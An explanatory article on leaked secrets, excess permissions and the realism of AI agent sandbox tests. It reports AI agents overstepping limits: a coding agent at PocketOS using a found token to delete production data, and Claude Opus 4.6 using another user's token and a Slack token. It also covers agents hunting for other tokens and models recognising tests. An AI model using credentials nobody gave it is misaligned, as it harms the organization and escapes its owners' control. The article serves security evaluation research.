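# Credential Hygiene in Real Organizations and the Realism of AI Agent Sandbox Tests

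## Background: what a sandbox test shows and what a deployed agent can reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and log in to services. The software returns the result of each step so that the model can choose the next one. Developers usually test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers or simulated networks where a mistake harms nobody. A typical sandbox holds little more than the task needs. Real organizations' systems also contain passwords in forgotten files, databases left open, and accounts with far more access than the work requires. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports on one count of secrets that developers had exposed through a single coding agent's saved command approvals. A sandbox result may therefore overstate or understate what the same agent could reach inside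 a company.

### The parts of an agent

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, represents an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority the agent has there. The vendor supplies the model and often the tools, while the environment and the authority depend mostly on who installs the agent and where. Goel calls much of P "ambient authority", meaning the credentials, network connections and operating-system privileges that happen to be present in the environment and that every tool inherits without anyone deciding that it should.

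An agent might be asked to fix a failing build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program and tests it. The build stops partway because it needs a package (a bundle of ready-made code) from the company's private package server, and the server rejects the login. The agent could reasonably switch to a public version of the package or tell the developer that the login has expired. It could also look for another login that works.

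### Why developers test in sandboxes

The word "sandbox" has two uses. For people who run agents, it means an environment that restricts what an agent can do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes it as a set of explicit limits on each component: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials unless somebody grants them. For people who test agents, it also means an environment for measuring what an agent does. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines it as a "controlled and instrumented environment" with mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. That paper's formal model treats the system under test, the environment and the boundary as separate terms, so any test result applies to all three together.

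There are good reasons to test agents in a restricted sandbox. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the agent can fail without causing irreversible harm, and that scores are comparable because every agent faces the same task under the same conditions. Restricting access also helps keep the scores honest, since an agent with access it doesn't need may tamper with the program that grades it instead of solving the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, therefore advises benchmark builders to grant only the capabilities that the task requires and to limit internet access to the hosts it needs.

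That is sound advice for a test of skill, and it also produces a *clean sandbox*, an isolated test environment with no stray secrets or excess permissions. Suppose the agent meets the failing build in one. It works in a container (a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files) that holds a copy of the code, the build tools and the expired login. The agent may well search for another login, but there are none to find, so it reports the problem and the transcript looks like good behaviour.

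Tests of hacking skill use richer environments. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", data that proves it got in. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of several machines for practising or testing attacks and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

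A cyber range contains deliberate weaknesses, but the agent in it is told to attack and has permission to use any password it finds. A range can therefore show how far an agent is able to get, but it gives almost no information about whether an agent doing an ordinary office task would use a password that nobody gave it.

### Secrets, credentials and permissions

A *secret* is a string that grants access, such as a password, a token, a private key or an API key (roughly, a password for programs). A *valid secret* is one that the service still accepts, and many old secrets are no longer valid. A *credential* is the secret together with the account it belongs to and that account's permissions. The distinction matters because two keys can look alike on disk while one permits reading a single folder and the other permits deleting the company's databases.

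Many accounts are *non-human identities*, meaning that software uses them rather than a person. For example, a build system may use one to download packages and publish finished programs. An agent may run under a non-human identity or under the account of the developer who started it.

When a service receives a credential, it makes two checks. Authentication establishes which account is making the request, and authorization determines what that account may do. In the example, the package server rejected the agent at authentication. If the agent had sent a colleague's valid token, the server would have authenticated the colleague's account, looked up its permissions and delivered the package. Neither check usually covers whether the colleague meant the agent to have the token. How both checks should work for agents is still unsettled. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry for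 input on this question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST.

The classic rule for setting permissions is *least privilege*, which NIST's glossary defines in several ways. One definition, which explicitly covers software acting for a user, is that the system should restrict access to the minimum necessary for the assigned task. An *excess permission* is any access an account has beyond that minimum. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating agents, gives the example of an agent that only reads data to write reports but whose database login can also delete tables. A *misconfiguration* is a setting that gives access nobody intended, such as one that lets people open a database without a password.

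The owner of a credential may not know what it permits. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, hit a credential mismatch during routine work, found a token elsewhere in the company's files, and used it to delete production data in nine seconds. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the chief executive did not know that it also allowed every other action in the hosting provider's interface, including deletion, and wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known.

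### The same build on a laptop

In the next example, the same failing build is on a developer's laptop. The agent runs under the developer's account, and the home folder has five years of work in it, including a key to the company's cloud account, a logged-in session for the company chat, and old configuration files, one of which contains a colleague's package-server token.

By default, little prevents the agent from reaching these files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, but it is off until the user turns it on, according to the product's documentation. Even then, commands can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user lists the files to protect. Requiring human approval adds little protection. Anthropic notes in its security guidance that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can.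 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

On the developer's laptop, the agent hits the same login error but has more ways to respond. The colleague's token would fix the build at once. The cloud key would open the company's storage, which may hold more secrets with their own permissions. The chat session would let the agent ask for help in the developer's name. Even an agent that uses none of these can reach systems beyond the laptop through its ordinary work, because a finished repair usually goes to the company's build pipeline. Goel describes such pipelines as privilege amplifiers because the agent triggers a job that runs with production credentials and deployment rights the agent never held. This also applies to an agent in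 a tidy container if the container connects to a real pipeline.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes two similar cases from its own offices. In the first, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in. The model searched for credentials, found a misplaced access token that it had identified as another user's, and used it. In the second, the model lacked a tool for searching internal documents. It found a Slack token on the computer, where staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions, and used the token to question a bot in a public channel from the user's account.

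### Reach and willingness

*Reach* is everything an agent could read, change or run from its starting point, including by using credentials it could find along the way. *Willingness* is how often an agent uses access that it found but that nobody gave it. On the laptop, the agent's reach includes the cloud storage even if the agent never uses the key to open it.

An agent's reach and its willingness to use that reach respond to different remedies. A company can reduce the agent's reach by revoking its cloud key, which leaves the model unchanged. Training the model to stop and ask makes it less willing to use the key, but the key still works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that sandboxing and network rules determine what an agent can reach even when it acts beyond its intended permissions.

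Safeguards in a deployed product can block actions that the model attempts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. One case it should block closely resembles the failing build. An agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. Because of such safeguards, an agent in a deployed product may appear much less willing to overstep than the underlying model is.

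A clean sandbox measures neither what an agent can reach beyond the task's own permissions nor how willing it is to use access it wasn't given. The designer chooses what is in the container, so measuring reach there only recovers those choices. Willingness is a fraction, w = u/n, where n is the number of times the agent came across access that nobody had given it and u is the number of times it used that access. In a clean sandbox n is zero, so w is undefined. The test log shows no misuse, even if the agent would have taken the first token it saw.

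Goel ran a small experiment that shows how much the environment alone can do. An agent built on GPT-5.1 worked in an environment whose variables contained secrets, and secrets leaked in ten runs out of ten. Goel then stripped the secrets from the environment and ran the scenario ten more times. Nothing leaked, and the agent still finished its task every time. The model was the same in both batches, so the zero is a fact about the environment. (The 100% is no forecast for other deployments. This was one synthetic scenario, and Goel designed it to bring the problem out.)

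The obvious remedy is *seeding*, which means placing synthetic secrets, wrong settings and excess permissions in the test environment for the agent to find. *Position* (2026), a paper on keeping AI systems controllable, describes tests in which every agent's workspace contained fabricated cloud keys, database addresses, passwords and a fake private key. Seeding makes n larger than zero, so researchers can measure the agent's willingness to use what it finds. Reach is harder to measure, because a fake key with no service behind it can show that the agent tried to use it, but not how much a working key would have let it access.

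### Which way the error runs

The *realism gap* is the difference between what a test environment shows about an agent and what would happen in a real organization. The main reason to think clean sandboxes understate the risk is that disorder in real organizations gives an agent extra steps to take, and a test without that disorder leaves them out. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is another concern because a model that suspects a test may behave better or hide what it can do. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an agent in a sandbox and asked it to work out where it was. It identified the institute from domain names in the network configuration, inferred an employee's full name from a username in another setting, and concluded that it was in an evaluation. The researchers tried to remove such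 clues, but they warn that an empty environment can also make a model suspect a test.

The evidence for the opposite case comes mainly from cyber ranges. AISI says its ranges are easier targets than real networks because they lack active defenders and defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. For that reason, the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Test designers also want their tasks to have a solution. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 says that after agents in one of its tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet, the institute added checks that each task is "solvable by the intended route". A real network may have no workable route. The key in the old configuration file may have expired years ago, and if it does work, somebody may notice. AISI also switches off some of the model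 providers' safety filters for these tests, which ordinary customers cannot do.

The criticisms of both kinds of test seem right, and they don't cancel out because they concern different omissions. The container test leaves out access that an agent might find by accident during an ordinary task, while the range leaves out the people and tools that would stop an agent that is already attacking. For the failing build, how much the container test misses depends heavily on what is on the laptop. If the expired login is the only secret there and the pipeline grants no extra access, the clean container was a fair copy. If the cloud key still works, the container left out most of what the agent could have damaged.

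## Counting leaked secrets in real organizations

Researchers can count leaked secrets only in data they can access: public code, private systems whose owners pay a security firm to scan them, servers left open, and files stolen by malware and then published. None of these is a random sample of companies. Every count also depends on software that identifies secrets, and that software makes many mistakes.

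### How scanners find secrets

Many services give their keys a recognizable format. For example, secret keys for the payment company Stripe start with "sk_live". A pattern detector searches text for these formats using regular expressions, which specify the characters a string may contain and their order. This works well only when the format is distinctive. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, ran TruffleHog, a popular open-source scanner, on the landing pages of about 10 million websites. For the 14 services they studied, it flagged about 2 million candidates. Of these, 1.9 million were supposed GitHub tokens, but only 119 of those worked. The GitHub rule matches 40-character hexadecimal strings, and web pages contain huge numbers of those for other purposes, such as session IDs and file fingerprints.

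Passwords and home-made tokens have no fixed shape. For these, scanners use generic detectors, which look for words like "password" nearby and often calculate the string's Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. Random keys usually score high because they use many different characters about equally often. But the formula ignores character order, so a long phrase can score just as high. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1 bits per character, almost exactly the same score as a random-looking 47-character string.

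The same study tested nine scanners on 818 public code repositories in which human reviewers had labelled 15,084 true secrets. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, with 75% of its alerts being real secrets, but it found only 36% of the distinct secrets. The open-source tool Gitleaks found 88%, but more than half of its alerts were false. ggshield, made by the security company GitGuardian, found only 46%, partly because it skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, and just 19% of its alerts were real. The study tested old versions, and vendors have updated their rules since, but *Argus* (2025) still counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks on only ten popular repositories.

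A scanner can also miss an ordinary key because of the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested three scanners on sets of 400 synthetic secrets, and they found between 60% and 100% of the secrets in each set. Gitleaks rejected keys followed by any of eight characters common in real code. TruffleHog missed every Amazon Web Services (AWS) key identifier that stood alone in a file, but found them all when the file also contained the matching secret key.

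After finding a possible secret, a scanner may check whether it still works by sending the service a harmless request. For AWS, Demir and colleagues used a call that only returns the identity of the account. If the call succeeds, the secret is valid. A failure is harder to interpret because the service may have blocked the researchers' computer, which probably happened to Demir and colleagues with three providers. Many other secrets can't be checked from outside, such as the password to a database on a company's internal network. A count of valid secrets is therefore a minimum. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the source of most of the figures below, estimates that 46% of critical secrets have no validity check.

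A company can also check its own code for leaks by searching for the exact secrets it knows it uses in production, as *Sniffing for Codebase Secret Leaks with Known Production Secrets in Industry* (2020) proposes. This should produce few false alarms, but it can't find forgotten secrets that aren't on the company's list.

### Code, containers and websites

GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It can also see inside private systems that academics rarely study. In 2025, it counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code), 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

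The total varies with the counting method. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls the previous year's figure "a vendor measurement, not a census", since it depends on what the detectors cover, what counts as a secret and how the company removes duplicates. GitGuardian originally counted 23.8 million new secrets for 2024, but lowered that to about 21 million after improving its filter for false positives and reprocessing the old data. GitHub counted more than 39 million secrets leaked across its platform in 2024. GitGuardian reports that the new filter is about 99% precise, but that figure comes from internal tests, and about 45% of its 2025 count comes from the error-prone generic detectors.

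The share of repositories with at least one secret is more useful for guessing what an agent would find. GitGuardian reports that it was 5.6% for the public repositories it monitored in 2025 and 32.2% for internal ones. Independent work roughly supports the public figure. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study by Meli and colleagues that found leaked secrets in about 3.5% of 4 million GitHub repositories.

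The 32.2% figure has no comparable outside check. GitGuardian can scan internal repositories only with their owners' permission, so the figure presumably describes its customers. They could be worse than average if companies buy secret detection after a leak, or better if careful companies buy it. The figure is at least close to the 35% GitGuardian reported the year before. The company explains the gap between internal and public code by saying that developers take less care when they think outsiders can't see their work. That's plausible, but some of the gap may come from the many small hobby projects on public GitHub that need no credentials.

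GitHub's experience suggests that counts of detected secrets can overstate how many matter. Recachinas (2026) reports on the company's blog that its security team scanned more than 15,000 internal repositories and found more than 20,000 secrets. About 90% of the alerts were inactive test data, which left roughly 2,000 that needed work. An agent searching those repositories would have found about nine inactive test secrets for each one that mattered. GitHub is only one company, though, and an unusual one because it makes a secret scanner.

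Secrets also leak through container images, which package a program with the files it needs. Developers can easily include a key by accident. Dahlmanns and colleagues analyzed 337,171 images and found secrets in 8.5% of them, after heavy filtering. (The most frequent match was an example AWS key from a library's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times.) They then scanned the internet for computers that identified themselves with the leaked private keys, and found 275,269. For ethical reasons, they didn't try any API keys on the services.

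They found secrets in 9.0% of images on Docker Hub, the main public registry, and in 6.3% of images on private registries, which doesn't fit the idea that private systems leak more. They suggest that people who run their own registry may understand security better. However, anybody on the internet could read the private registries in the study, and the researchers downloaded only up to 250 MB from each per scan, so they probably missed some secrets. GitGuardian ran a similar search for open registries in 2025 and found secrets in 18% of the images it scanned. That is almost three times the 6.3% figure, and it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the detectors.

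Estimates for websites differ far more. Demir and colleagues found 1,748 valid credentials on about 10 million sites. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) describes a December 2025 scan by the security company Intruder that found about 42,000 exposed tokens in about 5 million web applications. Much of the difference is probably because Intruder's total covers 334 types of secret, while Demir and colleagues counted only working keys for 14 services.

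Demir and colleagues also found that 62% of the exposures in JavaScript files were in bundles, files that a build process generates from the source code. Developers may keep a key out of the source code and still have the build insert it into the bundle. A scan of source repositories would miss these keys, but an agent working in the build pipeline could read them.

### Chat, tickets and documents

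Employees also paste passwords into chat messages and support tickets, especially when something is broken and they're in a hurry. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 68% involved only code, 28% involved only tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and 4% involved both. Because so few incidents involved both, cleaning up a company's code leaves most of the secrets in these tools exposed. The true share outside code may be higher than 28%, because the scanner can't find secrets in chat for customers who connect only their code.

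GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code alone. The ratings come from the company's own risk score, which combines clues such as the type of secret and where it appeared, so they're weak evidence of what the secrets give access to.

Despite these percentages, GitGuardian found incidents in only a small share of sources. In the previous year's data, 6.1% of Jira sources, 2.4% of Slack sources and 0.5% of Confluence sources had at least one. But an agent that can search every channel is more likely to find a working password than one that sees a single conversation, because only one of those channels needs to contain one.

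### What malware collected from 6,943 machines

The best evidence about individual computers comes from an attack on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. On November 24, 2025, attackers released malicious versions of hundreds of npm packages. When a developer or a build system installed one, malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 ran during the installation. It copied the computer's environment variables, which often include keys, and usually ran TruffleHog on the local files. It then published the results in public GitHub repositories.

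An agent running under the same account could generally read the same variables and files. The malware therefore did roughly what a researcher would do to measure an agent's access on a machine, but without permission and on thousands of machines at once.

GitGuardian collected 20,649 of these repositories. The malware's scans listed 8.3 million occurrences of 339,000 distinct strings, many of them false positives. For example, many supposed logins for the file-sharing service Box came from one of the malware's components. GitGuardian filtered the data with its own detectors and scanned the environment variables again. That left 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 distinct secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the distinct secrets were valid when the company checked.

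The secrets were very unevenly distributed. These are GitGuardian's figures, with some of its bands merged:

| Secrets on the machine | Machines | Share of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 3,869 | 56% |
| 10–20 | 1,040 | 15% |
| 20–50 | 857 | 12% |
| 50–100 | 772 | 11% |
| More than 100 | 405 | 6% |

Forty-four percent of the machines held more than ten secrets. The full report gives "~30%", which looks like a slip, since 29% is the share that held more than 20. With a tail this long, an average would describe few real machines. Dividing 3,760 valid secrets by 6,943 machines also doesn't give the number on a typical machine, because several machines in one company may hold the same key.

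The full report adds that each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. If that's right, deleting a key from one file would rarely put it out of an agent's reach, but the figure may be too high. The company's original analysis also gives an average of about eight locations per live secret, but doesn't say they were on the same machine, and it explains that the malware itself duplicated some tokens. When a victim had no GitHub token, the malware used an earlier victim's to publish the new victim's data.

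The same mechanism probably makes GitHub tokens overrepresented in the data, because the malware needed a working one to publish anything. GitHub tokens make up 1,071 of the 3,760 valid secrets.

GitGuardian classifies 59% of the machines as build runners, the computers that carry out automated builds. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), an analysis by another security company, puts the share of developer machines at only 23%. The distribution above therefore represents an agent in a build pipeline better than one on a developer's own machine. Wiz also found that two packages caused over 60% of the infections, which means the victims were mostly people and companies that used particular JavaScript tools. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* links the stolen data to 1,195 organizations, so the victims weren't just hobbyists.

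Several things lowered the count of valid secrets. Many owners seem to have revoked their keys before GitGuardian tested them. The malware also tried to download secrets from the victims' cloud accounts, but this almost never worked, which Wiz suspects was due to a programming error. It didn't reach code editors' caches or the folders where agents store their memories. An agent on the same machine might well have access to all of these.

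Wiz's count is a useful check on GitGuardian's, although both companies sell security products. Wiz found up to 400,000 distinct strings and could verify about 2.5% of them, or roughly 10,000. More than half of those were tokens that expire quickly, which leaves fewer than 5,000, not far from GitGuardian's 3,760.

All of this describes what was available to software that searched the whole machine. An agent repairing a build would normally open far fewer files and might never come across most of these secrets.

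### Secrets in agents' own tools

Connecting an agent to other software creates new places for secrets to leak. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to tools and data. A configuration file lists the MCP servers the agent should use and often contains their keys. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 were valid. The most common valid secrets were Google API keys, followed by database connection strings.

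Some official setup guides tell users to put the key directly in the file, so carelessness is only part of the explanation. The tools also give users few alternatives. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. GitGuardian's count covers only published files, so it excludes configuration files that stayed on users' laptops.

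Secrets also leak through skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that teach an agent a particular job. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They searched the code for secrets, then ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials and watched where those credentials went. They found 520 skills (3.1%) that leaked credentials, including 83 malicious ones. In 107 cases, a developer had written a real secret into the skill.

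The most common problem was scripts printing keys in output meant to help developers find errors. This accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in skills that were vulnerable but not malicious. In an ordinary program, the printed key ends up on a screen or in a log. When an agent runs the script, the output goes back to the model, which receives the key without searching for it.

Agents also help create leaks. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the 2025 commits that credited Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code commits were about twice as long for much of the year, so each had more chances to contain a mistake. By December their leak rate had fallen to about the human level.

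### How many secrets still work, and for how long

In 2025, GitGuardian also searched for company servers that were open to the internet by mistake. It scanned self-hosted GitLab servers, which store code, and Docker registries, which store container images. Its results are similar to those from the other places where it tested secrets:

| Where GitGuardian found the secrets | Secrets found | Valid |
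|---|---|---|
| Exposed GitLab servers | 57,000 | 12% |
| Exposed Docker registries | 23,000 | 15% |
| Machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2 | 33,185 | 11% |
| MCP configuration files on public GitHub | 24,008 | 9% |

The share of stray secrets that work may well be higher than about 10%, because the percentages count every secret that GitGuardian couldn't test as not working. On the GitLab servers, only 20,000 of the 57,000 secrets belonged to a known service. If those were the only ones the company could test, about a third of them worked, and the same calculation for the Docker images gives 38%. On websites, Demir and colleagues found comparable rates for services with distinctive key formats: 19% for AWS, 42% for Stripe and 51% for Slack.

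Validity also depends on what the secret is for. About 60% of cloud credentials in the Docker images worked, compared with 47% on the GitLab servers. The gap was much larger for credentials to code-hosting services, with 40% working in the images and 2% on the servers. GitGuardian attributes this to images being closer to production, where a key has to work for the product to run. The GitLab servers belonged to organizations that had already made one serious mistake, so other organizations may do better.

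Leaked secrets that are valid when found tend to stay valid for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that leaked on public GitHub in 2022 and were confirmed as valid at the time. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. The 64% figure covers only these confirmed secrets, although a heading in the report applies it to secrets leaked in 2022 generally. The figures for later years are similar, with 66% still valid for secrets leaked in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. It seems that owners who revoke a leaked key mostly do so within the first year, and that few of the others ever revoke it.

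Independent researchers have also found that leaked secrets can keep working long after they are exposed. Luke Marshall, a security engineer, scanned all of the roughly 5.6 million public repositories on GitLab's cloud service and found 17,430 working secrets, the oldest from December 2009 (*Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets*). Demir and colleagues checked old copies of the web pages where they had found valid keys, and learned that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. Both studies started from keys that still worked, which leaves out those that owners disabled quickly, so the average leaked key probably has a shorter life than these results suggest.

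Telling owners that their keys have leaked often doesn't get the keys revoked. Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organizations and then checked the keys every day for two weeks. Half of the exposed keys disappeared from the websites, but owners revoked only 26% of those that had worked at the start. After almost six months, 56% were still valid. Some owners may have thought that removing the key from the page was enough. Others may have kept the key active because replacing one that several systems share can break all of them.

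Removing a key from code is even less effective, because Git, the software behind both GitHub and GitLab, keeps earlier versions of every file. Copies that other people have made also keep the key. Chen and colleagues found that secrets developers had removed from their skills survived in more than 50 independent copies. An agent with a repository's full history can read a key that someone deleted years ago, and the key may still work unless the owner also revoked it.

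## Measuring misconfigurations and excess permissions

A credential that still works may give access to a great deal or almost nothing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2024), saw both outcomes in one test of a federal agency. Its red team, a group that attacks organizations with their consent, took full control of one section of the network but could go no further because it had no credentials for the rest. In the Windows part of the network, the team found administrator credentials that gave it control of the entire Windows domain, the accounts and computers that the agency managed together.

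An agent's reach therefore depends on the permissions behind the secrets it finds, which are harder to measure than the secrets themselves. An account's excess permissions are those it has but doesn't need for its work. A cloud provider can list the permissions an account has, but hardly anyone keeps a list of the ones it needs, so auditors usually substitute the ones it used recently, for example in the last 90 days. This method can wrongly flag a permission that the account needs only once a year to restore a backup, and it can miss one that the account uses every day but should never have had.

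### How permissions accumulate

Most excess permissions start with a reasonable decision. When a new accountant joins a company, the quickest way to set up the account is to copy a colleague's, including any access the colleague has collected over ten years. When someone moves from support to sales, an administrator adds the sales permissions on the first day because the person can't work without them. Removing the old permissions is less urgent, and nobody complains if it never happens. Some accounts stay active after the employee leaves. The Record, a news outlet, lists former employees' accounts among the easiest ways into the networks that CISA tested in 2023.

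Service accounts, which run scheduled jobs and connect programs to each other, have no leaving date. According to GitGuardian, they lose their owners as the people who created them change teams and projects are renamed. The connections keep working, so nobody touches them, and eventually nobody knows which jobs would fail if an account were removed or its permissions narrowed. GitGuardian sells tools for managing such accounts, but its explanation fits the slow repairs in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. In the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrong permission settings. It took one month to fix half of the cases where multifactor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) was missing or badly configured.

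CISA (2025) searched one organization's network for intruders and found none, but it did find many workstations with the same local administrator credentials. Staff had stored credentials insecurely, and those administrator accounts could log in remotely without restriction. An agent that found the shared password on one workstation could have used it to log in to the others.

Groups can hide permissions from the people who manage them. Many companies manage their Windows accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory, where administrators usually give permissions to groups and then put accounts into the groups. A group can also contain other groups. An account *a* therefore has the permissions

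P(a) = D(a) ∪ D(g₁) ∪ … ∪ D(gₙ)

D stands for the permissions that administrators assigned directly, and g₁ to gₙ are all the groups that contain the account, directly or through another group. Suppose an administrator puts the group Web Team into Report Readers so the web developers can see traffic figures. Two years later, a colleague puts Report Readers into Server Admins to get a reporting tool working. Every web developer can now administer servers, although neither administrator decided they should.

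Even P(a) can understate an account's reach, because some permissions apply to other accounts. For example, an account that can reset an administrator's password can then log in as that administrator.

### Old keys and open services in the cloud

The newest large set of cloud measurements is Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which covers thousands of organizations that use Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Datadog collected most of the data in September 2026. It sells monitoring and security software, so it benefits from alarming results. But all the organizations are its customers, and companies that pay for monitoring may look after their accounts better than most. The study counts keys and settings rather than unused permissions, so it measures excess permissions only indirectly.

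A long-lived key works until somebody revokes it, unlike a short-lived credential, which expires by itself. Among AWS user accounts with an active key, 30% had one that was more than three years old in 2026, up from 20% in 2023. For Google Cloud service accounts, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. Microsoft's equivalent fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13%. Old keys have had more time to end up in forgotten configuration files and chat messages, so they are probably the ones an agent is most likely to find by accident.

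Build pipelines deserve separate attention because they usually have permission to change the product that customers use. A pipeline can log in to the cloud with a stored long-lived key. It can also prove its identity to the provider each time and receive a credential that soon expires. Datadog checked which method organizations used with GitHub Actions, a popular service for automated builds:

| Cloud provider | Only short-lived credentials | Both | Only long-lived keys |
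|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

On AWS, the share in the first column was only 37% in 2024, so practice there is improving quickly. But a short-lived credential can have as many excess permissions as a long-lived one. An agent inside the pipeline can use it while the job runs, even if it would be useless to a thief the next day.

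Default settings seem to matter a lot. Azure automatically creates long-lived keys for its AI services, and 97% of organizations using those services leave the setting unchanged. On AWS, only 17% of organizations using Bedrock, its AI service, use the long-lived keys Amazon offers for it.

AWS customers can divide their work among many accounts under one management account. Datadog also found that 14% of organizations ran virtual servers in the management account itself in 2026, up from 9% in 2025. It warns that an attacker who takes over one program there may be able to compromise the entire organization. An agent on such a server could need few steps to reach the organization's other accounts.

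Data perimeters limit what a found key can do by rejecting even valid credentials if the request comes from an untrusted account or network. The share of AWS organizations with at least one rose from 40% to 55% in a year, although most protect individual storage areas and only 2.3% use the broader policies that can cover many accounts at once. Perimeters help against a thief who tries a stolen key from home. They probably do less against an agent on a company laptop or build server, whose requests may come from a trusted network.

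Scans from the internet also find services misconfigured so that anyone can connect to them. Executive Gov (2025) reports CISA data in which the average number of faulty encryption settings fell from 3.8 to 2.5 after the agency introduced its security goals. But industrial control systems remained exposed, and government bodies accounted for 63% of those exposures. The scans miss services open only to the company's own network, such as an internal database without a password, but an agent on that network could connect to these as well as to the services exposed to the internet.

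### Official penetration tests

CISA also runs penetration tests, authorized attempts to break in, for organizations that request them. Government testers have no product to sell, and they try the credentials they find, so their results show what those credentials open. The latest published set, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), covers 145 tests in the fiscal year 2023. (In its announcement, CISA (2024) counts 143, across several critical infrastructure sectors.)

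The testers most often got in through "valid accounts", meaning that they logged in with real credentials. This technique accounted for 41% of initial access, compared with 26% for phishing links. It also accounted for 45% of privilege escalation, the step from an ordinary account to a more powerful one. In about an eighth of the cases where testers obtained further credentials, they found them in ordinary files.

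CISA calls these percentages success rates, but for initial access they add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all successes. They are consistent with a total of 327 successful entries, 135 of which used valid accounts. That could mean valid accounts worked in nearly every test, or in far fewer if the testers counted several logins at the same organization. The figures therefore don't give the chance that a found credential will work at a particular company. CISA also warns in *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* that the sample is too small to be statistically representative of the country's organizations.

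Two newer tests show what permissions the credentials gave. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how CISA's red team took control of the Windows domains of a government body and a water utility, then got into their cloud accounts.

At the government body, the team exploited a wrong setting in the system that issues digital certificates, which users can log in with, much like passwords. The setting let requesters choose whose name went on a certificate, so an ordinary user could request one in an administrator's name and log in as that administrator. This step required no stray secret, so a secret scanner would have missed the problem. The team also found AWS keys with no expiry date in users' home folders, where an agent running under the same account could read them.

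At the water utility, the team found a service account's password in a plain text file on a software distribution server. They used the account to gain powerful rights over a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's login, and then copied the secret data needed to impersonate any user. A typical scanner would report the file as one exposed password, just as it would if the password were for an empty test database.

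A less obvious problem in the utility's cloud account was a disabled employee account, normally harmless, that still owned an application with permission to read and send email for everyone in the organization. The red team re-enabled the account, created a new secret for the application, and could then open every employee's mailbox from the public internet. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the team had entered the utility's cloud identity system through another account, which had too many permissions and no multifactor authentication.

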